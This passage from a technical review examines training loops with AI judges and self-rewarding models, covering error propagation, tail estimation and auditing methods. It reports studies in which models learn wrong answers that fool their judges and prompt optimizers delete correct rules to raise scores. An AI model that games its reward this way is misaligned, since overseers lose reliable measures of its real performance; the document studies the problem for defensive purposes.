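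A modest number of human labels can stop this drift by bringing ρ below 1. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats AI labels as a biased substitute for human comparisons and mentions recent work on combining many AI labels with a few reliable human ones. Under suitable assumptions, these methods are guaranteed to recover human preferences. The guarantee depends on the human labels, which more labels from the old judge cannot replace.

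### When the model judges itself

In the self-rewarding loop that Yuan and colleagues introduced in 2024, every update to the model also changes the judge. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) calls this the first widely noted training loop that was genuinely recursive.

The method assumes that a model can recognise a good answer more easily than it can write one. *Position* (2026) states this as a condition for self-improvement in general. If the assumption holds, the model's judgments contain information that its average output does not yet reflect; otherwise, the labels mostly repeat what the model already does.

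When a model judges itself, ρ is also likely to be high, because the judge and the model have the same misconceptions. The survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models favour their own outputs and that self-rewarding training strengthens this preference. It also cites a study in which political bias grew over repeated cycles.

#### What the guarantees bound

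Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, claim the first rigorous guarantees for such loops. They define the reward for an answer as the log of its probability under the current model. Each round therefore rewards answers that were already likely, while a KL penalty keeps the new model close to the current one.

Their main quantity is the policy condition number, κ, which is the average, over all prompts, of one divided by the probability of the model's most likely answer. A model that gives its most likely answer a probability of 50% on every prompt has κ = 2, and one that gives it 0.1% has κ = 1,000. For a single round with n examples, they prove that there are hard cases in which any method leaves the model giving its own most likely answer a probability of one half or less on a share of prompts of at least roughly √(κ₀/n), where κ₀ is the starting model's condition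 number.

For T rounds, they bound the share of prompts on which the final model gives its own most likely answer a probability of 1 − δ or less. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, the bound is

1/(γδ√n) · [ 1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2) ].

Here c is the lowest probability that any model in the loop assigns to its most likely answer on any prompt, and γ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the most likely answer and the second most likely. The second term in the brackets contains the influence of the starting model and shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds, but the first term remains.

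This bounds the model's certainty about its own answers, not the distance from human intent, and the formula includes neither human preferences nor correct answers. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the early rounds make the model consistent with itself rather than fitting it to an external preference.

For example, a model asked for the capital of Australia might answer "Sydney" 60% of the time and "Canberra" 40%. With exact training and a penalty weight of 1, each round squares both probabilities and rescales them, so the share of "Sydney" rises to 69%, 84%, 96% and then over 99%. The loop has succeeded by the theorem's measure, because the model is now almost certain of the answer it already gave most often, even though that answer is wrong. The log-odds of the wrong answer double every round, which is the recursion with ρ = 2.

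The same process also turns 60% for "Canberra" into near certainty. Over many questions, accuracy approaches the share of questions on which the starting model's favourite answer was right. Self-rewarding of this kind can therefore improve accuracy considerably if the model is usually right but inconsistent. Once the model answers every question with its favourite, further rounds can't improve accuracy.

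The theorem also supports repetition less strongly than the paper suggests. Because c is a minimum over all prompts and all rounds, including the start, κ₀ can't be larger than 1/c. The fading term is therefore never larger than the remaining term, so the bound can at most halve, however many rounds the developer runs.

The result does not directly cover Yuan and colleagues' loop either, because their model graded answers using a written scale, not log-probabilities. Fu and colleagues point out that experiments of this kind show fast early gains followed by a plateau, as would be expected from an exponentially fading term. But Yi and colleagues' mildly biased verifier can produce the same pattern, so a developer can't tell from the plateau what the model has converged to.

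Experiments with self-generated rewards also show why consistency is a risky target. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025) finds that most errors in such rewards are false positives, which reward wrong answers, and that these errors do more harm than failing to reward right answers. Training quickly becomes self-confirming when the reward closely follows the model's own confidence, including its confidence in wrong answers.

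#### One adapter for writing and judging

Sharing parameters between the writer and the judge can cause trouble even if the reward is sound. In *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation*, Batjargal and Tomuro (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter coding model on 311 short programming problems. They froze the original network and trained only an adapter, a set of added weights that made up about 1% of the total. The reward was the share of unit tests that a program passed, with deductions for errors, so the reward never came from the model grading its own work.

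One run used only this reward. The other also reused the generated programs to train the same adapter to pick the better of two programs and to repair a failed one. After five iterations, the second run's KL divergence from the original model was about 34 times the first's (0.0822 compared with 0.0024), even though its KL penalty was stronger. The average length of the programs the second run trained on fell from 185 tokens in the first iteration to 95 in the fifth and 86 in the sixth.

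Between the first and sixth iterations, its pass rate on the training problems rose from 59% to 70%. On HumanEval, a separate set of 164 programming problems, its success rate on a single attempt fell from 79.9% to 77.4%, below the original model's 79.6%. The run that used only the test reward peaked at 81.6% in the fourth iteration and fell back to 79.6% in the fifth.

Batjargal and Tomuro rely more on the drift and the shrinking programs than on the success rates. They ran each condition with one random seed, and a difference of 2 to 4 percentage points is only 3 to 7 problems. The second run also made more training updates, which may explain part of the drift. Repair examples had twenty times the weight of comparisons, so the experiment tests training on repair more than training on judgment.

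Even so, the drift adds a risk that Fu and colleagues' theory omits. They assume that training can produce the best possible model for each round's objective and that the adapter has no second task that could interfere with the first. Batjargal and Tomuro suggest giving the judging and repair tasks a separate adapter on the same frozen network, but they know of no test of this for code generation.

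## Measuring the tail of a judge's error before the loop starts

Whether a developer keeps, retrains or replaces the judge, the loop's result depends on the outputs near the top of the judge's ranking. Average accuracy is a poor guide to those outputs, but a developer can study them before any training, in five steps:

1. Draw a large pool of outputs for each of several hundred prompts, and have the judge score them.
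2. Obtain trusted labels of true value from people, a gold judge or an automatic check such as unit tests.
3. Plot average true value against score rank.
4. Plot how quickly high scores become rare among bad outputs.
5. Estimate a tail index, which is a number that describes how heavy the tail is.

### True value against score rank

For each prompt, the developer sorts the K outputs in the pool by score and then averages the true value at each rank over all prompts. The result is an estimate of the curve Q, and it gives the outcome of best-of-N for every N up to K. The output at rank j, counted from the lowest score, wins a random draw of N outputs with probability

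C(j − 1, N − 1) / C(K, N),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a.

In the opening example, the judge scored four answers 5, 6, 7 and 9. Suppose their true values are 4, 5, 7 and 6. The answer with the highest score wins half of all random pairs, the second a third and the third a sixth. The average true value is 5.5 for a random pick, 6.17 for best-of-2, 6.25 for best-of-3 and 6 for best-of-4. Even four labelled answers can therefore show true value rising and then falling as the judge chooses from more answers.

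Gui and colleagues use this formula for their tests on real outputs. They warn that an average over all prompts can mix easy prompts, where the curve peaks early, with hard ones, where it peaks late. If the average curve has several peaks, the developer should plot the groups separately.

Labels usually cost more than outputs, but most of the pool doesn't need them. When the judge picks the highest-scoring of 256 outputs drawn at random from a pool of 1,024, its pick is one of the pool's 16 highest-scoring outputs more than 99% of the time. The developer can label those 16, plus a small random sample of the rest to estimate the starting average.

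### The log-survival plot

The rank plot ends at the highest score in the pool, and any guess about higher scores depends on the shape of the error's tail. That shape is easiest to see among outputs with the same true value, such as wrong answers, because their scores differ only through error. Gui and colleagues recommend plotting the logarithm of the share of these outputs that score above x, with x on the horizontal axis. At high x, the steepness of this curve is the rate λ from the one-round analysis, so the curve keeps getting steeper under normal error, becomes straight under Laplace error and flattens under Student-t error.

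When errors have variance 1, as in the running example, an error above 6 is less likely than an error above 3 by a factor of about 1.4 million if errors are normal, 70 if they are Laplace, and 7 if they follow a Student-t distribution with three degrees of freedom. Raising the threshold from 6 to 9 lowers the chance by another factor of 70 under Laplace error, but only 3 under Student-t error.

However, the Laplace and Student-t distributions are almost indistinguishable up to an error of 3, with 0.72% of Laplace errors and 0.69% of Student-t errors above that level. At the probabilities given in the first section, 10,000 wrong answers include only about one error above 6 if the errors are Laplace and about ten if they are Student-t. A developer therefore needs thousands of bad outputs to tell a permanent gain from one that selection will eventually undo.

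Prompts also differ in their typical scores, so the developer should make a separate plot for each prompt or at least subtract each prompt's average score before plotting. If true value is continuous, the developer can use a narrow band of low-value outputs in place of the wrong answers.

Measuring only the wrong answers is enough only if the judge's error is independent of an answer's true value. When answers are either right or wrong, the developer can drop that assumption by plotting a second line for the right answers. Gui and colleagues show that the odds that an answer with a given score is right equal the odds before selection multiplied by the ratio of how common that score is among right answers to how common it is among wrong ones. If high scores become rare more slowly among wrong answers than among right ones, this ratio falls towards zero as the score rises, and the top of the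 ranking fills with wrong answers even if right answers score higher on average.

### Two estimators of the tail index

The Hill estimator uses the k largest values in a sample, x₁ to x_k, and the next largest, x_(k+1):

ξ = [ log(x₁ / x_(k+1)) + … + log(x_k / x_(k+1)) ] / k.

If the three largest scores are 8, 6 and 5 and the next is 4, ξ is 0.44. For Student-t error with ν degrees of freedom, ξ approaches 1/ν in large samples, so it approaches 0.33 when ν is 3.

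The Hill estimate is positive even for a light tail, so analysts check whether it settles at one value as they change k. The estimate also depends on where the scale starts. Adding 10 to every score in the example would lower ξ from 0.44 to 0.15 without changing any of the judge's picks.

The generalized Pareto fit avoids that problem by using only the amounts by which scores exceed a high threshold. It assumes that the chance of an excess above y is

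(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ),

where σ sets the scale. A positive ξ means a heavy tail, zero means an exponential one and a negative ξ means that the scores have a maximum.

With n scores above the threshold, the standard error of ξ is about (1 + ξ)/√n. By this formula, a developer needs about 85 such scores to distinguish Student-t error with three degrees of freedom from ξ = 0 with 80% power, and about 830 for ten degrees of freedom. If the threshold is the 95th percentile, the developer needs about 1,700 bad outputs in the first case and 16,600 in the second. The real requirement is higher, because the formula assumes that the scores above the threshold already follow their limiting distribution.

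The index can't separate all the cases that matter for a training loop. Normal, Laplace and log-normal errors all have ξ = 0 in the limit, but selection has a different end point under each. With log-normal error, which is heavy-tailed, selection eventually loses the whole gain. A clearly positive ξ is a warning, but a value near zero doesn't show that a judge is safe.

### What researchers have measured in reward models

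In 2024, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, which has 7 billion. They used 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens, as well as the 16,000 Llama texts mentioned earlier, for which Starling's scores were roughly normally distributed.

The Pythia model's scores for the random sequences also looked normal, but Starling's were harder to interpret. Their tail was heavier than a normal distribution's, and the Hill estimate was about 0.20 over part of its range but fluctuated elsewhere. The researchers gave more weight to the Llama texts because a chat model is a more realistic starting point than random tokens.

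They also used a search method designed for attacks on language models to look for inputs that Starling overrated. After 1,000 steps, the best input scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33. But the Llama model would almost never write that input. A model that wrote it 1% of the time would be 13.35 nats from the Llama model, slightly further than ten rounds of best-of-4, and its average score would be only about 0.02 higher. The search covered a tiny fraction of the more than 10^2000 possible sequences, so it can't rule out worse inputs.

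These measurements are of scores, not errors. If true value has a limited range, light-tailed scores imply light-tailed error, because the error can exceed the score by at most a fixed amount. Without that limit, Kwa and colleagues note that a heavy-tailed true value and a heavy-tailed error could cancel out in the score, though they consider this unlikely. A more serious problem, as in the length example, is that scores alone don't show which outputs have the large errors.

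More recent evidence also points to light tails. In *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, Li, Qian and Mou (2026) had a 1-billion-parameter model complete each of two partial answers to a competition mathematics problem 5,000 times, then scored the completions with a Skywork reward model. The scores as a whole were irregular, but the top 20% closely matched the upper part of a normal distribution, with R² values of 0.996 and 0.999 (1 is a perfect fit). Nine other partial answers showed the same pattern.

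The researchers use this pattern to predict the result of a large best-of-N selection from a small sample. They estimate the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the matching normal distribution from the top 10% of scores. They then predict a winning score of μ + σE(N), where E(N) is the expected value of the largest of N standard normal draws.

This method predicts the judge's score, not the true value, and Li and colleagues leave judge error to future work. Their accuracy guarantee assumes that the tail stays normal beyond the sample. If one output in 50,000 received a wildly inflated score, a sample of 5,000 would contain no such output about 90% of the time.

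Together, the two studies make heavy-tailed error look unlikely among ordinary outputs of the models tested. They provide little evidence about errors that depend on an output's true value, because neither labelled the outputs.

### How a tail estimate goes wrong

A developer who does find a heavy tail may be looking at an artefact. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, tried to distinguish four language models by the tails of their toxicity scores, using Detoxify, a classifier that rates text between 0 and 1. Each model completed 30,000 prompts. Zhou fixed the main rules in advance:

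- Each sample needs at least 500 scores above the threshold.
- A standard test must not reject the generalized Pareto fit.
- ξ must change by less than 0.05 when the threshold moves by two percentage points.
- Two values of ξ count as different only if they are more than 0.10 apart and their 95% intervals don't overlap.

Zhou compared tails only when the models' average scores were nearly equal, both overall and in the worst tenth. Without these rules, the data would have supported three false findings.

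In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, only 100 scores were above the threshold, and adding noise to one model's inputs seemed to raise ξ from 0.69 to 0.97. With 30,000 prompts, the two values were 0.907 and 0.916. The pilot's fit had passed its test, so passing the test did not show that the estimate of ξ was reliable.

The scale of the scores caused another false finding. On the original 0-to-1 scale, ξ was between 0.9 and 1.2 for all four models, which would mean extremely heavy tails, but the test rejected the fit for three of them. Zhou then replaced each score s with its logit, log(s/(1 − s)), which has no upper or lower limit. At the 99th percentile, ξ was between −0.18 and 0, and all four fits passed.

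Even on the logit scale, an apparent difference between models could come from the choice of threshold. At the 97th percentile, the estimates for two models differed by 0.139, and their intervals did not overlap. No pair passed all the rules at the other four thresholds tested. Small changes in the threshold also moved one of the two estimates by more than the rules allowed.

Zhou concluded that tail shape did not distinguish the models, but the evidence is limited. Only one pair had averages similar enough to compare, and its difference of 0.095 was just below the cut-off. So far, the rules have confirmed a difference only in simulated data. Toxicity scores are not judge errors, but a developer who fits a tail to a judge's scores faces the same problems with sample size, scale and threshold.

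The problem with scale also limits how useful any tail index is for predicting the effect of best-of-N selection. Taking logits changed ξ by about 1 but didn't change the order of the scores, so best-of-N would pick the same outputs either way. The index predicts the effect of selection only on a scale where the score is the true value plus an independent error, and a developer usually doesn't know whether a judge's scale meets that condition.

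### An audit that uses only ranks

Gui and colleagues propose a statistic that doesn't depend on the scale. They take the average true value of outputs above a high rank τ and subtract the average of all outputs:

T = (average of Q(u) for u above τ) − (average true value).

For a pool of 32 outputs, the judge's top four are compared with all 32. If T is negative, the judge's favourite outputs are worse than a random pick.

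Their simulations covered 162 combinations of true-value distribution, error type and correlation, each with 20,000 sets of 512 outputs. The researchers counted a decline only if the 95% interval for the drop from the peak to 512 draws excluded zero. They found declines in 24 of 54 combinations when true value was spread evenly over a fixed range, 28 of 54 when answers were either right or wrong, and 17 of 54 when true value was normally distributed. The simulations test the theory but can't show how common failures are, because the researchers chose the error types.

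#### Mathematics

In a test on real outputs, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model generated 256 answers to each of 500 competition problems and 1,319 school problems, and four reward models scored them. When given both the question and the answer, none of the reward models showed a confirmed decline up to 256 draws.

One judge, Tulu, failed on the competition problems when it saw only the answer. Accuracy peaked at 4 draws and was 6 percentage points lower at 256. The answers it ranked in the top 1% were correct 3.1 points less often than the average answer. When it also saw the question, its top 1% were correct 5.4 points more often than average.

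The confirmed decline disappeared when the researchers kept the usual chat format and put a placeholder where the question had been, so the missing question was not the whole cause. In the failing test, they had entered the answer as if the user had written it, and this change of format may have confused the judge. A developer should therefore audit a judge with exactly the prompt format that the loop will use.

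#### Code and other tasks

The broadest test used a public collection with 32 responses per prompt from four language models. It covered five tasks: mathematics, science questions, general knowledge, programming and following instructions. With 13 reward models, this gave 65 combinations of judge and task. Only six had a negative T, all on the programming task.

Three of these judges lowered accuracy from the second draw onwards. By 32 draws, accuracy had fallen by 16.5 percentage points with Starling, 17.1 with InternLM2-7B and 7.6 with Nemotron. Nemotron has 340 billion parameters, so size alone did not prevent the loss. With a fourth judge, Eurus, accuracy peaked at 2 draws and then fell by 5.9 points.

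The wrong programs that these judges ranked highest looked more polished than other wrong programs. They were about 13% longer, and more of them had valid syntax and a written description of the function. Gui and colleagues don't treat this as proof that polish caused the high scores.

The same judge could also be safe with one model and harmful with another. For Eurus, T was +13.0 points on programs by Llama 3 8B and −12.7 points on programs by Claude 3 Haiku. A good result for the base model may therefore not hold for later models in the loop.

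#### Does the statistic predict harm on new prompts?

The researchers split the prompts for each combination into two halves. If T was negative on one half, they used that half to choose a limit on the number of draws, then checked whether the limit helped on the other half. Swapping the halves gave 130 tests, and the chosen limit clearly helped in nine of them. T distinguished these nine from the other tests well. When one of the nine was paired at random with one of the others, T was lower for the one from the nine 98.3% of the time.

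Pairwise accuracy did almost as well, at 97.2%, and the difference was too small to be reliable. Unlike in the simulations, no judge in this collection combined high pairwise accuracy with a bad top, at least up to 32 draws. Four of the six judges with a bad top ranked a right program above a wrong one less than half the time, so even a simple accuracy test would have identified them.

The spread of the top scores gave the correct order in only 35.5% of comparisons, which is worse than guessing. A developer with a small budget would do better to label a few top-ranked outputs than to analyse many unlabelled scores.

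### Judges with a bounded scale

A judge that scores from 1 to 10 can't have strictly heavy-tailed error if true value is on the same scale, because no error can exceed 9. Kwa and colleagues point out that the same is true of any judge that reads texts of limited length, because there are only finitely many such texts. They therefore call a distribution effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large values and a heavy-tailed curve fits it well over its range.

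Bounding the scores can prevent catastrophic Goodhart when training maximises the average score with a KL penalty, because no rare output can have an enormous score. It doesn't protect best-of-N, because best-of-N uses only the order of the scores.

Suppose a judge gives a 10 to 5% of outputs, of which 60% are right, and a 9 to 15%, of which 80% are right. The remaining 80% of outputs all get the same lower score, and 44% of them are right, so 50% are right overall. In each round, the judge picks the best of four outputs, and the next model reproduces the distribution of those picks exactly. The share of right answers is 61% after one round, 68% after two, 61% after three and 60% after four. It falls after the second round because the judge's top score is less reliable than the one below it, even though no single error is large.

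Ties can hide this kind of fault. Gui and colleagues give every output in a tied group the group's average true value, which is correct when the developer breaks ties at random. In their public collection, the typical combination of judge and task had at least one tie in 73% of prompts, but ties affected which outputs counted as the top four in only 7%. Ties at the top will be more common with a ten-point scale. If 5% of outputs get full marks, about 13 of 256 share the top score, and the rank plot is flat across them, however much their true values differ.

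Averaging several scores for each output, as Yuan and colleagues did, breaks many of these ties and creates a new order at the top of the judge's ranking. An earlier audit of single scores did not test that order, so the developer should repeat the audit with the averaged scores.

Tail estimators are misleading here too. Zhou shows that when scores pile up at the maximum, ξ goes to −1, the value for a uniform distribution. The pile-up causes this, so it isn't evidence that the top scores are accurate. The logit correction also fails for a judge that gives exact 10s, because the logit of the maximum score is infinite. The developer can still check how many of the outputs that scored 10 are good.

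### How many rounds a pool can cover

Gui and colleagues prove that testing selection on a pool of K draws cannot guarantee how it will perform on a larger pool. For any measured curve, they construct another that matches it as closely as desired up to K draws, but whose gain over random choice eventually disappears. They advise developers never to extrapolate a rising curve past K draws.

In a loop, the relevant number is the cumulative N. Four rounds of best-of-4 amount to best-of-256, so a pool of 512 outputs per prompt covers them, but a fifth round would need 1,024. The table shows the requirement for 500 prompts, assuming exact retraining and an unchanged judge.

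| Rounds of best-of-4 | Outputs per prompt | Outputs to generate and score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 256 | 128,000 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 512,000 |
| 6 | 4,096 | about 2 million |
| 8 | 65,536 | about 33 million |
| 10 | 1,048,576 | about 524 million |

By the same count, the mathematics pools cover four rounds and the public collection, with 32 responses per prompt, covers two. The finding that failures were rare in that collection therefore doesn't apply to a ten-round loop.

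Reading the judge's top pick for each prompt can give an earlier warning than the average. Suppose the judge gives its highest scores to a type of worthless output that the base model writes once in 10,000 tries. With 256 outputs per prompt, such an output will be the top pick for about 13 of 500 prompts. Those 13 picks lower the average too little to notice, but a person who reads all 500 may recognise the pattern. After six rounds of best-of-4, these outputs would be a third of all picks, and after seven, about four fifths.

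A developer can also repeat the audit during the loop. After four rounds with exact retraining, each output of the new model is equivalent to the best of 256 from the base model. A fresh pool of 256 outputs per prompt from the new model then covers rounds five to eight. For 500 prompts, the two audits need 256,000 outputs in total, while a single audit of all eight rounds at the start would need 33 million. The second pool also includes any new kinds of output that the model has learned to write.

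## What training runs with AI judges have shown

A training run shows what a model learns to write when a judge's score is its reward, whereas an audit only tests the judge on outputs that already exist. Several studies from 2026 trained models against imperfect judges and separately measured the models' actual performance. Their results appear to conflict. In some, the judge's score rose steeply while accuracy did not change. In others, models learned almost as well from a judge that gave wrong verdicts 20% of the time as from a perfect one.

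### One long run and many rounds

Most of these studies train one model against a fixed judge for a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning, and only a few repeat whole rounds. At each step, the model writes new answers, the judge scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. A long run therefore resembles many very small rounds with an unchanged judge. It can show which of the judge's errors the model finds and how far the score moves away from true value.

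A single training run with a fixed judge shows less about how far a model can move over a loop. Many runs penalize the model for moving away from the starting model, but each round of a loop has a new starting model, so ten rounds can go much further than one run with the same penalty. A single run also doesn't show how much error the next judge would inherit. If a judge's error does damage in a single run, it will probably do damage in a loop with that judge too, but a run without such damage doesn't show that ten rounds are safe.

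### Self-play without an answer key

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters over repeated rounds, using the model as its own judge. In each round, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 school mathematics problems, judged them, and then trained on pairs of accepted and rejected answers using direct preference optimization. Zhou measured whether the answers were correct with an answer key that the judge never saw.

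On 1,319 new problems, the judge accepted 71.6% of the answers before training and 93.8% after two rounds, while accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%. In a longer test, acceptance stayed near 90% over five rounds, and accuracy still showed no clear change. The model's wrong answers had become more convincing. When Zhou kept the original judge fixed, the share of wrong answers that judge accepted rose from 65% to 89%.

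When the same training rewarded agreement with the answer key, the judge's acceptance did not inflate, and accuracy rose by 3 points. So the inflation came from rewarding the judge's verdict. However, the model could learn very little here even from perfect feedback, so the flat accuracy when the judge's verdict was rewarded is weak evidence about how much a bad judge limits a model's learning.

The gap between acceptance and accuracy has a ceiling. If A is the accuracy, F the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts and M the share of right answers that it rejects, then

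acceptance − accuracy = (1 − A) · F − A · M,

which cannot exceed 1 − A. At 20% accuracy the ceiling is 80 points, and two rounds took the gap to 73.5. It could hardly grow any further, because the judge already accepted nearly all of the wrong answers.

Zhou had deliberately kept accuracy low by using an answer format that left no room for reasoning. When the model could write out its reasoning, it started at an accuracy of 76% to 88%, and the gap was only 9 to 13 points. The main result therefore describes a model working close to the limit of its ability. Chance also affects the result. In a repeat with a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, acceptance rose by 16 to 21 points in three of five runs and did not rise in the other two, so a developer who ran the loop once might have seen no problem.

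Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, found a similar pattern in single runs against fixed judges. Wang trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on the same kind of problem, using group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares several answers to one question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The judges accepted more and more answers, but accuracy on new problems rose by no more than 4 points in any of the 12 combinations of model and judge. Training on the correct answers raised accuracy by 5.4 points for the larger model and produced no detectable gain for the smaller one, so here too the models had little to learn. Models tended to fool the more accurate judges less deeply, with a correlation of −0.69 across the 12 combinations.

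#### Replacing the judge or changing what it does

A different judge can also miss the errors that the first one let through. Zhou rescored the trained model's wrong answers with other judges. A Qwen judge with 14 billion parameters, which the model had never trained against, accepted 57% of the model's wrong answers before training and 77% afterwards. The rate rose from 76% to 92% for a Gemma judge and from 48% to 57% for a Llama judge.

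Requiring all three model families to agree did not solve the problem. When Zhou used that rule as the training reward, the share of wrong answers that passed rose from 41% to 73%, and the share of them that a judge outside the group accepted rose from 56% to 85%. In the earlier recursion for judge error, ρ is zero only if the new judge's errors are unrelated to the old one's. In this experiment the judges' errors were related, even though the judges came from different developers.

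Changing the judge's procedure worked much better. The Qwen judge accepted 72% of wrong answers when instructed to check them by recomputing, and 1.2% when it first had to write down its own answer. Zhou also trained against a stricter version, in which the judge solved the problem without seeing the model's answer and accepted only a match. Over two rounds, this judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers.

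This method needs a judge that can solve the task and answers that a program can compare exactly. The Qwen judge solved 93% of these problems. On programming problems, the smallest judge became easier to fool when it committed to a solution first, because most of its solutions were wrong.

### Ten rounds with an image classifier

Among the researchers discussed here who retrained a model's weights, Ferbach and colleagues ran the most rounds, though they worked with small images instead of text. Their generator had learned from 50,000 photographs divided equally among ten classes, such as planes. In each of ten rounds, it produced 50,000 images, and the researchers retrained it on 2,500 of them. They picked these with the soft choice rule described earlier, using a classifier's confidence as the score. The classifier identified 92.4% of test images correctly.

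The score was not designed to favour any class, since a confident "plane" counted as much as a confident "frog". But classifiers are more confident about some classes than others, and this was enough to drive the class shares further and further apart. Small preferences compound over repeated rounds. If each round raises the odds of one class against another by 10%, ten rounds take them from even to about 2.6 to 1.

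This is the clearest case of a persistent error that grows each round, and a check after the first round would have shown only part of it. Ferbach and colleagues measured the class shares and the classifier's score but did not measure image quality separately, so the experiment doesn't show whether individual images got worse.

### Loops that rewrite prompts

A loop can also improve a system by rewriting its prompt without changing the model's weights. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of such loops in production, mostly for reviewing contracts. In one of them, a judge compared the system's explanations with those of human reviewers and strongly favored certain standard terms. The optimizer rewrote the prompt so that every explanation contained them. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision in finding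 defects did not improve.

In another loop, a software fault had labeled a contract as compliant even though it lacked the required tax clauses. The judge correctly followed this wrong label, so it counted the system's correct warning as a mistake. The optimizer then deleted the tax rules from the prompt.

Wahi also tried to repair a judge that rated the quality of 54 code repositories on a five-point scale. Over six rounds, only the judge's instructions changed:

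| Round | Change to the judge | Exact agreement with the reference ratings | Average error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 46.3% | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions against leniency | 44.4% | 0.69 |
| 3 | Score caps for one type of memory fault | 46.3% | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step checks | 44.4% | 0.65 |
| 5 | Score caps for a second type of memory fault | 42.6% | 0.72 |
| 6 | Reasons before the score | 51.9% | 0.57 |

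Wahi concludes that rewriting the rubric does not help and that changing the order of the output does. But the sample has only 54 repositories, so each is worth 1.9 percentage points. The judge agreed with the reference ratings on 28 repositories in round 6, compared with 25 at the start. People had rated only 15 of the 54, and a model tuned to their ratings supplied the rest. The evidence about the rubric is better, because four rewrites left the judge's errors roughly unchanged. A developer therefore shouldn't expect changing the prompt to have the same effect as replacing the judge.

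A loop can overstate its progress even when the judge is unbiased. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) studied 19-generation loops that accepted new candidates based on 16 to 128 test items. Such comparisons suffer from regressional error, which the researchers corrected for by counting only an estimated share of each measured gain, similar to the factor k for normal error. The correction removed most of the average bias, but with 16 items the bias in individual settings still ranged from −8.5 to +5.8 points. The researchers also scored only the first and latest candidates on items the loop never used for selection, which gives a developer an independent estimate of progress with little extra testing.

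### Which errors spread to new questions

A model trained on a judge's error can memorise the particular answer that the judge overrated, or learn a rule that it then applies elsewhere. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, separated these two effects in 814 training runs. They trained Qwen and Llama models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". The reward was 1 for an answer the judge marked correct, 0 for one it marked wrong and 0.5 for an abstention. Each run used 750 training questions and lasted 120 steps. Yue and Vance measured true value on about 750 other questions, using an answer key and an audit by a stronger model whose verdicts matched those of human annotators on 93% of items.

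One grader rewarded an arbitrarily chosen 35% of wrong answers and always gave the same answer the same verdict. After a model was trained with this grader, the grader accepted 83% to 85% of the model's wrong answers on the training questions but only 35% to 36% on new ones, about the rate expected by chance. Real AI judges showed a similar pattern. A judge rewarded wrong answers from the model trained on its verdicts more often than other judges did, by 34 percentage points on the training questions and 3 points on new ones.

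Errors about a whole kind of question had a different effect. The training set contained 12 questions about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia, that the Llama model answered correctly. One strict judge rejected 11 of the 12 answers. When tested after training on former-state capitals that were not in the training set, the model refused to name 98% of those it had previously got right, but it still named the capitals of present-day states. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it got 94% of the refused capitals right, which shows that it had not forgotten the answers.

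To check that these few verdicts were the cause, Yue and Vance copied a judge's decisions and changed only its verdicts on those 12 answers. In a fairly lenient version, the model refused 5% of new questions about the capitals of former states when the judge accepted all 12 answers, and 90% when it rejected them all.

The students also magnified differences in how often their judges rejected correct answers on different topics. One judge rejected 84% of the Llama model's correct answers about former states and 46% of those about present-day states. The student trained with that judge refused to answer 89% of questions about former states and 5% of those about present-day states, so a difference of 38 percentage points grew to 84. Magnification like this could push ρ above 1 if the student then labelled data for the next judge. The study stops after one run, so nobody knows whether the magnification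 continues.

A judge's preference for a form of answer spreads as easily as its doubt about a kind of question. In all eight runs with a judge that rewarded long answers, the trained models gave longer answers to new questions. Overall refusal rates can hide the damage from a judge's errors. Models trained by strict judges refused about as many questions they knew the answers to as models trained with equally frequent random rejections (25.5 and 26.6 per 100 questions), but the strict judges' models concentrated their refusals in certain categories. A majority vote of five judges didn't prevent this, because the judges shared the same doubts.

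The best alternative to a judge was the untrained model's majority answer. Yue and Vance sampled 32 answers per question before training and rewarded the majority answer if at least 20 samples agreed. On average, this worked about as well as training with an answer key, and the models refused to answer only about one in ten questions about the capitals of former states. Because they fixed the votes before training, the reward could not change as the model grew more confident, as it does in the self-rewarding loops discussed earlier.

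### How much error training tolerated

On the other side, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) studied artificial noise in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on 374 short programming problems and scored its programs with unit tests. In some runs, each time a problem came up, they chose at random, with a fixed probability, whether to reverse all its test results. They then tested the trained models on 90 other problems, using correct test results.

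Without noise, the model's average score rose from 0.487 to 0.890 after about 250 steps. With up to 20% of problems reversed, the final score was within 1 point of that. It was 2 points lower with 30% reversed and substantially lower with 40%. These estimates are rough because each setting had only a few runs, and the loss at 20% noise could be as large as 2.9 points.

Reversing every result for a problem also reverses which programs GRPO reinforces. If this happens with probability p, the average training signal is (1 − p) − p, or 1 − 2p, times the clean one. At 20% noise, the average signal still points in the right direction at 60% of its clean strength, and at 50% it is zero.

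Noise did slightly more harm when it affected programs separately. The final score was 0.863 when 10% of program results were reversed and 0.852 when 10% of individual test results were reversed, compared with 0.884 for the runs without noise. When a language model predicted the unit test results instead of the tests being run, the best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one, compared with 0.900 for real tests. Each judge's score comes from a single run.

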